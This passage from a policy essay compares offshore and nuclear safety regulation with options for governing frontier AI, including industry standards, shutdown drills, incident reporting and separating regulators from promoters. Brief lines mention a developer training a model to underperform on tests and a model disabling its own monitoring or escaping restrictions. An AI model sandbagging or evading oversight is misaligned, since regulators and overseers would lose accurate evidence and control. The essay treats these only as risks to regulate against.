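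World Oil also objected that some of the equipment did not exist yet, and cited a forecast by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie that the rule would put 105,000 to 190,000 jobs at risk by 2030. Both criticisms concerned the proposed rule. Interior changed several provisions before the final version and relaxed others in 2019, so later job figures are not a fair test of the forecast.

### Rules that the industry writes

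BSEE takes most of its technical detail from industry bodies, whose standards gain the force of law when BSEE cites them in its regulations. BSEE's *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2026), a final rule from June, added 23 standards to the 125 already in the offshore regulations and updated 40. Most concern the measurement of oil and gas. An act of Congress requires federal agencies to use standards from voluntary industry bodies where they can, and there are good reasons to do so. The companies' engineers know the equipment, and BSEE expected its June rule to add no costs because the industry already followed the standards.

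But API also lobbies for the companies that have to comply. In the 2018 letter, it opposed the government's testing interval and asked BSEE to adopt the one in API's own standard. An industry committee can also be slow. API published the first edition of its standard on cementing off layers of rock that fluids might flow from in May 2010, a month after the cement failed at Macondo.

Bud Danenberger, a former federal offshore regulator, cites the delay to that standard as an example of weaknesses in the process. In *This Well Control Rule comment, endorsed by 7 trade associations* (Bud's Offshore Energy, 2022), he argues that regulators "cannot cede their authority" to standards bodies and must step in when a standard is deficient. The current rule allows this, since the regulation prevails wherever it conflicts with API Standard 53. For years, the government's limits on leaks from certain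 safety valves also differed from API's, until a research project helped resolve the disagreement.

Danenberger has also noted that companies usually comment on proposed rules together. In *Well Control Rule* (2023), a collection of posts from Bud's Offshore Energy, Danenberger explains that a consensus recommendation tends to be less rigorous than what some companies would have proposed alone. Only three operating companies sent their own comments on the 2022 proposal, and these largely repeated the trade associations' comments.

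Adopted standards can also become outdated. Only the edition cited in the regulation is binding, so a better one has no legal effect until the government issues a new rule. In 2025, SEMS still used the third edition of API's management standard, although API had published a fourth in 2019. Automatically adopting the newest edition would avoid the delay, but it would let a private body change the law.

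Interior continues to rely on these standards. *Offshore Measurement, Safety Standards Updated* (gHale, 2026) reported that Interior had proposed further updates on 24 November. One stated aim was to draw on standards that the industry revises regularly "rather than relying on specific government requirements".

### What the rules could require of AI developers

A law on frontier models could contain close counterparts of several offshore requirements. They differ in how far engineers agree on what to measure:

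| Requirement | Offshore counterpart | Is there an agreed measurement? |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the model's weights to a set security level | Pressure rating of a blowout preventer | For individual safeguards, but not for the overall level |
| Run set tests before release | Negative pressure test | No; many tests exist, but no agreed pass mark |
| Show that the company can shut a model down or restore an earlier version | Regular tests of the blowout preventer | For the time taken, but not for whether every copy has stopped |
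| Report serious incidents by a deadline | Reports on failed equipment | For the deadline, but less so for what counts as an incident |
| Have an outsider verify each of these | Independent verification of shear rams | For ordinary computer security, but not for dangerous capabilities |

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who steals them can run the model. In 2024, the research organisation RAND proposed five security levels for weights, from resisting amateurs to resisting the most capable states. A law could require a particular level before a company trained a model above a certain size. It could also require specific safeguards, such as a limit on how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. At one megabit per second, a thief would need about 93 days to copy a one-terabyte file. An inspector could check that limit in an afternoon. The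 overall security level is harder to verify, because a failed break-in test shows only that one team did not succeed.

Tests before release are the least settled. A law could specify the questions a model must answer about making a virus, the tools it may use, the number of attempts and the maximum score. But a model's score can change considerably with better instructions or more computing time, and a developer could train the model to do badly on the test. More fundamentally, a test about viruses measures knowledge, which is only one of the things an attacker would need, whereas offshore crews test a blowout preventer with the same kind of pressure it must hold in an emergency. Nobody knows how to convert the model's score into a probability of catastrophe.

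A standard could require a company to practise shutting down its models. Every three months, for example, it would have to stop a model on its own servers, record the time from the order to the last response, and restore an earlier version. The drill would have to be realistic, because a routine test can miss the conditions of a real emergency. Macondo's shear ram failed on off-centre pipe, which a routine test would not have reproduced. A model working by itself on customers' computers may have started other programs, so the company would also have to find those and cancel the model's passwords. Drills could not cover weights that had been stolen or that the company had published for download.

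Some AI laws already set deadlines for reporting incidents, but their weak point is how they define an incident. Engineers can tell whether a blowout preventer sealed, but they can disagree about whether a model that got around a restriction was dangerous, badly instructed or merely persistent. A detailed rule could avoid some of these arguments by listing events that a company must always report, such as unauthorised copying of weights or a model disabling its own monitoring.

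Governments could start outside checks with the auditors who already certify companies' computer security against international standards, but no comparable qualification exists for judging whether a model could help build a weapon. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether the regulator should approve the verifiers or let companies select them, which BSEE has decided differently in each version of its rule.

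### Easy to enforce, hard to write

The best reason for such rules is that a breach is easy to prove. If a company has no record of a required test, the regulator does not have to show that the company's reasoning was unsound or that anyone was in danger. Under ALARP, the two sides can argue for months over whether a precaution would cost grossly more than it was worth. Ease of proof matters more for AI than for oil, because a new regulator will know much less than the developers and may not be able to win an argument about how a model works. It could still establish that a required drill never took place or that a report arrived a week late. Clear rules also apply equally to every developer, and an honest company can know in advance whether it has complied. But the rules don't help if nobody asks for the evidence, as happened at Macondo, where nobody asked for proof that the ram could cut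 the pipe.

The most serious reply is that governments have no settled engineering standard for testing frontier models. In offshore drilling, by contrast, API Standard 53 recorded decades of experience with blowout preventers, and the Interior Department said in 2016 that companies were already building new rigs to the updated industry standards. Officials mainly had to decide which existing practices to make compulsory and where to go further. A regulator that fixed a test for AI now might lock in a poor one, and companies would then have a reason to pass that test instead of developing better ones.

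It could instead ask the developers to write the standard, but that would recreate the problem with API in an industry where only a handful of companies have the expertise. The European Union already has a similar arrangement for AI in sensitive uses such as hiring. Companies that follow its official standards are legally presumed to comply with the AI Act, and they can sit on the committees that write those standards. The committees missed their original deadline in 2025.

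This reply is strongest against compulsory capability tests. Lawmakers could require limits on data leaving a server, timed shutdowns and reporting deadlines now and revise the numbers later, because these rules do not depend on understanding why a model behaves as it does. But they mainly make models harder to steal and speed up the response when something goes wrong, so a developer could meet all of them and still release a model that was dangerous in ordinary use.

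## The case for separating the safety regulator from the promoter

An official at the Minerals Management Service (MMS) approved BP's drilling permit without asking for proof that the shear ram would work. MMS also leased the seabed to oil companies and collected the government's share of their income. Nobody has shown that this dual role made the official less careful. But safety cases and technical standards rely on officials who are willing to hold up a project, and advocates of separation argue that officials will be less willing if their own agency wants the project to go ahead.

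### How promotion can weaken safety

Part of the problem is that an agency with a dual mandate can report how many leases it sold or reactors it licensed each year, but it cannot count the accidents it prevented. In a hypothetical case, an inspector wants one more test on an offshore well, which would delay $20 million of royalties by a year. At an interest rate of 5%, the delay costs the public $1 million. If the test reduces the chance of a $50 billion spill from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000, its average benefit is $5 million, so it is worth doing unless it costs the company more than $4 million. But the agency's accounts would show revenue $20 million below target and no benefit, because there would almost certainly have been no spill without the test either.

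A conscientious agency head could still order the test, but advocates of separation doubt that this would happen often enough. The politicians who want the revenue also set the agency's budget, and ambitious staff notice when their superiors reward colleagues who get projects approved. Promoting the industry also tends to be the bigger job, so it takes up more of the leaders' time.

Conflicts between safety and promotion are worse when they are hidden, and they are easier to hide inside a single agency. Two separate agencies that disagree have to write to each other, and a minister or a legislature may have to choose between them.

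### The US Atomic Energy Commission

The best-documented example is the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). A 1954 law made it responsible for both encouraging the use of nuclear power and regulating its safety. The AEC tried to protect the public without imposing requirements that would inhibit the industry's growth, according to *Our History*, by the agency's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

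This became much harder in the mid-1960s, when electricity companies began ordering reactors in large numbers. Between 1965 and 1970, the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about 50% while its caseload grew by about 600%, according to a longer history published by the NRC. The average wait for a construction permit rose from about a year to more than 18 months, and the companies complained bitterly. The new reactors were also far larger than any in operation. Experts had assumed that a reactor's containment building would hold even if the core melted, but in 1967 an AEC task force reported that it might not. Safety now depended on the emergency cooling system, which floods the core with water if a pipe breaks, and there was little experimental evidence that it would work.

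The AEC was planning a test reactor in Idaho to find out. But it diverted money from that project and from other safety research on existing types of reactor to develop the fast breeder, a reactor that produces more fuel than it uses. The AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, called the breeder "a priority national goal". In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a small model. About 90% of the cooling water flowed out through the broken pipe without reaching the core.

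The model's core was only 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor, so the result was far from conclusive. The AEC still tried to keep it from the public, and withheld information about it from the Joint Committee, which oversaw the agency for Congress. Seaborg was seeking President Nixon's support for the breeder at the time, and the NRC's historians list the risk to that programme among the reasons for the secrecy.

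This is close to direct evidence against dual mandates. The same leaders controlled the safety and development budgets and moved money from safety to development. When they received bad news about safety, their role as promoters gave them a reason to keep it quiet. Seaborg did respond to the tests by asking the White House budget office, for the first time, for more safety research money. The Joint Committee had also been pressing for the breeder and faster licensing, so a separate regulator would have faced some of the same pressure.

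The Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974) described the AEC's regulatory division as "weak and undernourished". In 1969, regulation received $9 million, or 3.8% of the AEC's combined spending on regulating nuclear power and developing civilian reactors. By 1974 it received $54 million, or 14%. The AEC had begun to correct the imbalance before Congress broke up the agency, although regulation still had only 1,400 of its 7,439 staff. Development took up so much of the commissioners' time that they left most regulation to a director below them.

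The Nixon administration's bill would have moved development to a new agency and renamed what remained of the AEC. The Senate committee thought this insufficient because the regulator would have had no safety researchers of its own and would have had to use the developers' staff or outside contractors, much as the AEC's regulators already did. The committee wanted to give the regulator research staff and guaranteed access to the developers' laboratories and information.

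President Ford signed the final act on 11 October 1974, and the two successor agencies began work on 19 January 1975 (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The NRC took over regulation, and development went to the Energy Research and Development Administration, which became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977. Congress was also responding to an energy shortage and wanted a stronger agency to develop new sources of energy, so the split served promotion as well as safety. Both supporters and critics of nuclear power favoured the split.

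In a blog post, the NRC (2014) claimed that the split had "led the way in ensuring credible oversight" of the industry, though the NRC is not a neutral judge. Four years after the NRC opened, about half the core melted in a reactor it regulated at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, without a major release of radiation.

### Britain's offshore inspectors

Britain's Department of Energy employed the inspectors who visited Piper Alpha, and it also licensed companies to look for oil and oversaw oil production. In 1980, an official committee under the engineer J. H. Burgoyne recommended leaving safety with the department, although its two trade unionist members dissented. Lord Cullen reached the opposite conclusion ten years later, and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) took over in April 1991. HSE had no responsibility for oil output, and it already regulated chemical plants and nuclear sites.

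The British case provides little evidence of how much separation helps by itself. The government also introduced safety cases within two years of the transfer and planned to quadruple the offshore division's staff, so any later improvement could have come from either of those changes.

### The Minerals Management Service

The Interior Department created MMS in 1982 because the US Geological Survey, a scientific agency, had been collecting oil royalties so badly that an official inquiry doubted whether taxpayers were getting their fair share. *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian*, a statement to Congress by the head of a watchdog group, calls royalties "a buried mission" at the Survey. The department gave MMS the job of collecting them, along with leasing, permits and safety inspections. Investigators of the Deepwater Horizon spill later wrote, in a passage quoted in Safety+Health's *Blame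 to go around*, that "from birth, MMS had a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling".

In its final report of January 2011, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling pointed out that the law required both "expeditious and orderly development" of offshore oil and protection of workers and the environment. The Minerals Management Service (MMS) had little guidance on how to balance these goals. Politicians wanted lease revenue and companies wanted quick permits, and over many years this often pushed MMS towards development. MMS already had separate divisions for managing revenue and offshore resources, but this did not solve the problem.

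The commission gave several examples. MMS tried under several administrations to make companies adopt safety management systems, but industry opposition delayed the rule until September 2010, after the spill. MMS also proposed requiring companies to report more data on accidents and near misses, but gave up when the White House budget office agreed with the industry that this would cost too much. Over twenty years, MMS's budget for leasing, environmental work and regulation stagnated or fell while deepwater production boomed. In the Gulf of Mexico it had about one inspector for every 54 facilities, compared with one for every five in the Pacific, according to the National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012).

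A dual mandate explains only part of this. A separate safety agency would also have needed the budget office's approval for the reporting rule and depended on the same Congress for money. The rule on management systems came out a year before Interior separated safety from leasing, so the disaster had evidently weakened the industry's opposition before the reorganisation.

Interior divided MMS in two steps. In October 2010, the Office of Natural Resources Revenue took over royalties. A year later, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management took over leasing, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) took over safety. The National Commission called the plan "a significant improvement" but did not think it would protect safety officials from pressure to increase production, since all three offices would still answer to the Interior Secretary.

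The commission recommended an independent safety agency within the Interior Department, with its own legal powers. The President would appoint a director with an engineering or technical background for five or six years, subject to the Senate's approval. Industry fees would pay for the agency, whereas existing inspection fees covered only about 3% of the regulator's budget. The commission's co-chairs told a House committee that a statute would be the best way to secure a term lasting beyond one administration (Graham and Reilly, 2011, *Testimony of Senator Bob Graham and the Honorable William Reilly*).

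Congress never passed such a statute. In 2026 Interior merged the safety and leasing bureaus again, over the objections of former investigators of the spill (Stevenson 2026, *‘Exceedingly reckless’*). Separating the bureaus may also have mattered less than either side assumed. Carrigan found in *Reform in Real Time* that the separation had done little to change how the government managed oil and gas.

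### Japan's nuclear regulator

Before the Fukushima disaster of March 2011, Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. Officials moved between NISA and the rest of the ministry, so an inspector who obstructed a colleague's plans could later work for that colleague.

An independent inquiry set up by the Japanese parliament held 900 hours of hearings and reported in July 2012. It concluded that the accident was "manmade" and resulted from "collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO", the company that ran the plant, according to an extract in beSpacific's *Report*. NISA had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the plant could cut off all its electricity, but had not made TEPCO deal with the risk. The inquiry blamed the way Japan organised and regulated nuclear power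 more than the competence of any individual.

The inquiry also described NISA's relationship with TEPCO as "regulatory capture", according to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*. Moving NISA out of the trade ministry would have ended its dual mandate, but TEPCO would still have known more about its reactors than the regulator did and had good reason to resist expensive changes. The inquiry's recommendations therefore went beyond relocation to include closer monitoring of power companies and detailed requirements for a new regulator, according to Common Dreams' *Fukushima Nuclear Disaster 'Clearly Man-Made', says Parliamentary Panel* (2012).

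Japan replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority in September 2012. The new authority has five commissioners with fixed terms and is attached to the environment ministry. The law that created it barred its staff, in principle, from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power, which gave them less reason to please a future employer.

### Degrees of separation

Article 8 of the *Convention on Nuclear Safety*, an international treaty, requires countries to "take the appropriate steps to ensure an effective separation" between the functions of the nuclear regulator and those of any body "concerned with the promotion or utilization of nuclear energy". The regulator must also have adequate authority, competence, money and staff. The convention had 95 parties in April 2024, according to the UN's nuclear agency (IAEA, 2024).

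Japan had joined the convention long before Fukushima. Article 8 refers to separate functions and does not say that the regulator must be in a different ministry, so a government can claim to comply while one minister supervises both jobs. "Separation" has in practice meant at least four arrangements:

| Degree | Example | Who settles a conflict between safety and output? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate staff | The AEC's regulatory division, before 1975 | The heads of the agency |
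| Separate bureau | BSEE and the leasing bureau, 2011–2026 | The Interior Secretary |
| Separate department | HSE's offshore inspectors, from 1991 | Ministers from different departments |
| Independent commission | The NRC, as Congress designed it in 1974 | The commissioners, unless Congress changes the law |

With each row down the table, it becomes harder to overrule the regulator without anyone noticing. The AEC's leaders could shift money from safety to development within their own budget. To overrule BSEE, an Interior Secretary had to give an order to a bureau with its own director, but didn't have to consult anyone outside the department.

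An independent commission is still exposed to political pressure. The President chooses its members, and Congress can complain about delays or change its budget or powers. Fixed terms help only if the President cannot easily dismiss commissioners early, and the NRC has lost some of its independence since 1974. Industry fees protect a regulator from budget cuts meant to weaken it, but they can give it an interest in having more companies to charge. The National Commission wanted its proposed safety agency to be close enough to the leasing office to coordinate with it, so the agency would have combined features of a bureau and a commission.

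### Where AI's overseers sit

As of late 2026, none of the main government bodies that examine frontier models is an independent commission. Each belongs to a department that also tries to expand the AI industry:

| Overseer | Parent | What else the parent does | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | US Commerce Department | Promotes exports of American AI | Tests models, mainly by agreement |
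| AI Security Institute | UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Attracts data centres and supports British AI companies | Tests models, mainly by agreement |
| AI Office | European Commission's department for digital policy | Funds AI research and computing centres | Enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models |

CAISI also has something of a dual mandate. When the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute in June 2025, it told the new center to test models for security risks and to oppose foreign regulations that it considered an unnecessary burden on American technology. An official who found a serious flaw in an American model might therefore strengthen the case for foreign rules that CAISI was supposed to resist. The EU's AI Office also does both jobs, since some of its units promote innovation while others enforce the law. Dividing the jobs between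 units of one office is the weakest degree of separation, and this weakness matters more in Brussels because the European Commission can fine a developer.

The American and British bodies mostly cannot stop a company from releasing a model, so the comparison with MMS is loose. The AEC's cooling tests are a closer parallel, because a government laboratory may get a worrying result while its minister is negotiating with the same developer over a new data centre. Someone in the department would then have to decide whether to publish it. No public record like the AEC's shows that this has happened at any of the three. The argument for moving them is therefore preventive and rests on what happened in other industries.

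Testers who rely on voluntary agreements would still face pressure from developers after moving to another department, because they need the developers' goodwill to see unreleased models. To be independent of the companies, they would need a legal right of access, much as the Senate committee wanted the nuclear regulator to have guaranteed access to the developers' laboratories.

### Government as customer and investor

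Governments also buy AI and increasingly have money at stake in it. In July 2025, the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. A government that relies on a model has reason to want it tested thoroughly, but also reason to want it kept in use. Which reason is stronger may depend on whether the government has another supplier.

In August 2025, the US government agreed to take about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel, mostly in return for grants that the Commerce Department administered. In December, President Trump announced that the government would take 25% of the proceeds from Nvidia's sales of one of its advanced chips to China. As with an oil royalty, the government earns more when the company sells more. Britain has set aside up to £500 million for a unit in its technology department that backs domestic AI companies.

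These interests are still small compared with the oil revenue that MMS collected, and most are in chips or young companies rather than the developers of the most capable models. For now, governments probably care more about economic growth and, in the United States, about staying ahead of China. Presidents and prime ministers share those aims, so moving CAISI out of the Commerce Department would free it from one promoter but leave it under another, the White House.

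### Proposals for an independent AI commission

In 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested a new American agency for AI to a Senate committee, and senators from both parties also called for one (Kelly, 2024, *Paths to an AI Agency*). Kelly found that the United States had usually assembled earlier agencies from existing offices, often after an obvious crisis, and that small agencies with a narrow task were easier to set up than large ones. Advocates of an AI commission want Congress to act before a disaster, which has precedents. Congress broke up the AEC because the public had lost trust in its regulation, and no major reactor accident had forced the decision.

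ControlAI, a campaign group concerned about human extinction, makes one of the more detailed proposals in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*. The proposal would turn the AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, into a permanent regulator outside the Commerce Department. The President would nominate commissioners with staggered terms, the Senate would confirm them, and neither party could hold more than a bare majority of the seats. Fees from AI companies could pay for the agency.

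The commission would also have far more power than CAISI. A developer would need a licence to train a model using more than 10^25 calculations, and large data centres and companies building applications on licensed models would need licences too. An expert board could order a company to shut down a dangerous model. The commission would prohibit AI that surpassed humans at general tasks or improved other AI systems.

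These powers are separate from the question of where in government to put the regulator. Congress could move CAISI out of Commerce and leave it with only the power to test models and publish the results, or it could give the Commerce Department a licensing power. Someone who thinks ControlAI's prohibitions are extreme could still support an independent commission, and might have more reason to, because there is more to gain from putting political pressure on an agency that can stop a company from training a model than on one that can only write a report.

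ControlAI treats the institute's location as negotiable. In a footnote, it says that moving the institute out of Commerce has costs as well as benefits, and that Congress could leave it there, put it in another department such as Energy or Homeland Security, or create a body to coordinate several departments. It advises against the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, because their legal restrictions would make it harder to work with American companies. The Energy Department would be an odd choice for a regulator meant to be free of promotion, because it inherited the AEC's development work and its laboratories now build some of the government's largest computers for AI.

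Funding an AI regulator would also take more care than funding one for nuclear power or oil. The NRC can charge the owners of dozens of reactors, but a commission for frontier AI would get most of its money from a handful of companies. If one of them paid a quarter of the budget, refusing it a licence could force the regulator to cut staff. Congress could avoid this by requiring developers to pay a fixed levy whether or not they received a licence.

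## The case against a separate safety agency

Critics of a separate safety agency argue that it duplicates other officials' work, faces no consequences for blocking useful projects, and may still answer to a president who wants the industry to grow. The Interior Department cited duplication in July 2026 when it reunited the two offshore bureaus it had separated after the Deepwater Horizon spill.

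### Reuniting the offshore bureaus

On 10 July 2026, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed Order 3451, which combined the leasing bureau, BOEM, and the safety bureau, BSEE, into the Marine Minerals Administration (MMA) under a single director. In the order, the Department of the Interior's *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, Burgum argued that mistakes by companies had caused the disaster, not the way Interior organised its regulators. The reforms that followed, such as stricter standards for blowout preventers, were now in regulations that the merger would not change. Two bureaus also needed two sets of executives, computer systems and support staff, although their offices were often in the same places.

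The two bureaus did duplicate work. A company that wanted to drill needed BOEM to approve its exploration plan and BSEE to approve its drilling permit, so officials in both bureaus had to study the same project. But Burgum kept the office that collects royalties separate, under a different assistant secretary, to avoid conflicts of interest. Interior therefore accepts that the people who collect the money should not regulate safety, but denies that leasing creates a similar problem. That distinction is hard to draw because companies also pay the government for leases and, according to the order, the merger will help advance the administration's "energy dominance" priorities.

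Blaming the companies also doesn't settle much about whether to merge the agencies, since safety regulators exist because companies make mistakes. The national commission on the spill had blamed MMS's dual mandate for "a confusion of goals that weakened the agency's effectiveness". Northey and Stevenson reported that the commission's lead investigator called the merger plan "exceedingly reckless". Juliette Kayyem, who directed the national response to the spill, said that in a combined agency "the push to focus on the licensing starts to overwhelm".

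The regulations are also less permanent than Burgum implied, because Interior can rewrite them. The department's web page on the merger, *Transition to the Marine Minerals Administration*, promises "No Regulatory Rollbacks", which seems to mean only that the merger itself changes no rules. Less than four weeks after the order, Interior proposed easing the Arctic drilling rule, the second such attempt under President Trump (Anchondo, 2026, *Interior moves to ease Obama-era Arctic drilling requirements*).

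Walter Cruickshank worked for the offshore regulators for more than 40 years and once ran BOEM as acting director. In *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge* (Northey and Stevenson, 2026), he says that before the split, offshore safety came up with Interior's leaders mostly after an accident. Once safety had its own bureau, its director automatically attended their regular meetings. Cruickshank thought the merged agency could still give safety the same prominence, but only if its managers wanted to. By his account, separation made attention to safety routine, regardless of who was in charge.

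Congress was divided over the merger. *Lawmakers greet remarriage of offshore energy agencies with concern, shrugs* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that several Republicans welcomed the plan as streamlining, and that some senators had apparently not heard of it a week after the announcement. Senator Jeff Merkley accused Burgum of breaking the law by not notifying Congress in advance. Two days before Burgum signed the order, four Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, to examine the merger. In their letter (Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee, 2026), they asked, among other things, whether Interior had set measurable goals for the new agency and planned for enough staff and scientific expertise. GAO said it was deciding whether to take on the work.

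The two bureaus had about 1,500 full-time staff under the Biden administration and about 1,000 by April 2026, and the Trump administration proposed cutting that to 874. The top offshore safety official in Alaska wrote in a public comment that staffing there was "below sustainable levels", and was put on leave by the administration after the comment made news. Burgum told Congress that centralising support staff would leave room for "more inspectors". Most of the staff losses came before the merger, so having a separate safety bureau had not protected its staff from cuts. The merger may make future cuts to safety harder to see, since one director will divide a single budget between leasing and inspection.

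Matt Giacona, the MMA's acting director, had run BOEM before the merger. *Trump’s head of offshore leasing leaving for Halliburton* (Patteson, 2026) reported in late August that he would leave at the start of September for Halliburton, the oilfield services company that had pumped the cement that failed at Macondo. Career moves like this make people suspect regulatory capture, though the move is not evidence of favouritism in office. Officials can leave a separate safety agency for the industry just as easily, unless the law forbids it.

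### The cost of excess caution

Just as an agency that promotes an industry has an incentive to regulate it too lightly, an agency responsible only for safety has an incentive to regulate too strictly, because it hears about every accident it allowed and almost never about the benefits it blocked.

Suppose that a regulator is deciding whether to delay an AI model for six months of extra tests. The model would help doctors save 1,000 lives a year, so the delay would cost 500. There is also a 1-in-10,000 chance that the model will cause a catastrophe that kills a million people, and the tests would halve that chance. On average, this saves:

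1,000,000 × (1/10,000 − 1/20,000) = 50

Delaying the model for the tests would lead to the deaths of 500 patients and save 50 lives on average. A cautious official would still order the tests, because nobody could identify those patients, while everyone would know who had approved the model if the catastrophe happened. If the chance of a catastrophe were 1 in 1,000, the tests would save 500 lives on average, as many as the delay would lose. The right decision therefore depends on a probability that nobody knows how to estimate.

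Jack Devanney, an advocate of nuclear power, concludes that one agency should be responsible for both its benefits and its harm. Devanney would rather leave the balance to the market, with a fixed scheme for compensating victims, but thinks a dual mandate is the best form of government control. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Commission, which had such a mandate, oversaw some of the cheapest power plants ever built. France put its nuclear safety office inside the industry ministry and largely replaced fossil fuels in its electricity supply. Japan, whose regulator belonged to the trade ministry, built about 60 reactors, taking less than four years each on average. All three countries later set up separate regulators, which Devanney calls "guaranteed stagnation". When Japan's prime minister wanted reactors to restart quickly, the head of the new regulator replied that it aimed to remain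 uninfluenced by the debate over whether to use nuclear power. Devanney accepts that this was the correct reading of the law but thinks the law itself was at fault.

Japan is a poor example for this purpose, since its old regulator had not made Fukushima's owner prepare for a tsunami. After the accident, Japan shut down all its reactors, and most have not restarted. Devanney acknowledges that if a regulator gives safety too little weight, the public may reject a technology altogether. That happened in Japan under the arrangement Devanney wants to restore. Most of the AEC's plants ran for far longer under its successor, the NRC, so the AEC cannot take sole credit for their safety record.

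The NRC's effect on reactor building in the United States is harder to establish. In his May 2025 order on the NRC, Trump cited the number of reactors built as evidence against the agency. Between 1954 and 1978, the government authorised 133 reactors that companies went on to complete. Only two of the reactors authorised since then have entered commercial operation.

But the collapse began before the NRC could have caused it. Growth in electricity demand slowed after the oil crisis of 1973, interest rates rose, and companies eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978. The two recent reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, took about four years to license and then more than a decade to build, at over twice the expected cost. The NRC licensed a similar pair in South Carolina in 2012, and the owners abandoned them half-built five years later. The NRC also licensed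 several reactors that nobody started to build.

Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, found that more than half of the rise in American construction costs between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" factors such as supervising workers. Regulation probably accounts for some of that, because a rule that changes during construction can force engineers to redesign parts of a plant and workers to rebuild them. The NRC very likely made reactors slower and more expensive to build, but it was one cause among several.

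Governments can also discourage excess caution without giving the regulator the job of promoting the industry. Britain's HSE does not promote any of the industries it regulates, yet ALARP limits the precautions it can demand. This only partly answers Devanney, since ALARP includes what a precaution costs the company but may leave out what the public loses when a project never happens.

### Changing the nuclear regulator without merging it

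Congress tried a similar remedy in the ADVANCE Act of July 2024, which passed with large bipartisan majorities. The act kept the NRC separate but required it to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power or its benefits to society. It also reduced fees for developers of advanced reactors and set a timetable of about two years for certain applications. In January 2025 the NRC adopted a mission that includes "enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology. This brings the NRC closer to a dual mandate, although it still does not fund reactors or earn royalties from them.

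Trump went further by executive order. In February 2025, he required independent agencies to submit important draft rules to the White House budget office. The May order gave the NRC at most 18 months to decide on a new reactor and a year to decide whether an old one could keep running. It also told the NRC to reconsider its radiation limits and to consult the Defense and Energy Departments about them. The AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission’s Independence* objects that both departments want to speed up the adoption of AI, whose data centres need a lot of electricity. The institute, a critic of the AI industry, also claims that the departments lack relevant experience with radiation limits, but both run reactors and nuclear weapons sites. Its concern about White House supervision is stronger, because the budget office works for the president and can now hold up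 a safety rule before the public sees it.

In June 2025, Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner, without giving a cause. The NRC has meanwhile sped up its reviews. It approved a small reactor design from NuScale in May 2025, and its staff finished the safety review of TerraPower's planned reactor in Wyoming that December, both ahead of schedule. The NuScale review was nearly complete when Trump signed the May order, so the orders cannot explain all of the speedup. Neither reactor design has yet operated commercially, so there is no operating experience to show whether the faster reviews missed anything.

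### A separate agency can still answer to the president

Most proposals for an independent American regulator rely on commissioners with fixed terms whom the president cannot dismiss over a disagreement. On 29 June 2026, six of the nine Supreme Court justices held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that this protection was unconstitutional for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. The law allowed the president to dismiss commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", but Trump had dismissed one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, for being out of step with his administration's priorities.

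Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who must be able to remove anyone who exercises it on the president's behalf. The FTC makes binding rules, investigates companies and takes them to court, all of which the majority considered executive power. The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, which had protected such commissions since 1935. In dissent, Justice Sotomayor argued that the Constitution says nothing specific about removal, and that the early history was much less clear than the majority claimed.

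The ruling directly concerned only the FTC, but dozens of agencies, including the NRC, have similar protections. Those protections are now "on precarious legal footing", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). On the same day, the court upheld protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve because of the central bank's distinct history. A new AI commission would have no such history. If it could license models or order a developer to shut one down, as ControlAI proposes, the president could probably dismiss its members at will.

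The court left open whether Congress can protect officials who exercise no executive power from removal by the president. A body that only tested models and published the results would fit that description better than a licensing commission would. If Congress can protect such officials, it could make an AI body independent of the president, but only by withholding executive powers such as licensing.

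Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks the president's power to fire officials defeats the case for an AI agency. In September 2026, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) took the post as a warning. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted a new cabinet agency, Senator John Thune wanted an office that could block AI releases, and the Treasury wanted an industry-run regulator that reported to one of its officials. Under each plan, someone the president could fire would make the final decision. Gadinis proposes instead that independent experts write standards and outside auditors check whether AI companies meet them.

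Gadinis overstates how much the president gains. Commissioners whom the president can dismiss must still obey the law that created their agency, and a company can sue if they do not. Congress could also restrain a commission by requiring a quorum, or more than a simple majority, before it acts, as the Congressional Research Service suggests. If three of five commissioners came from the president's party, a rule requiring four votes would give the other party a say. The president could still leave seats empty, though, and an agency without a quorum could not act. Gadinis's own model also depended on government. The international accounting standard-setters became independent of the industry only after the US Securities and Exchange Commission refused to recognise their rules unless they did.

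### The export controls on Anthropic's models

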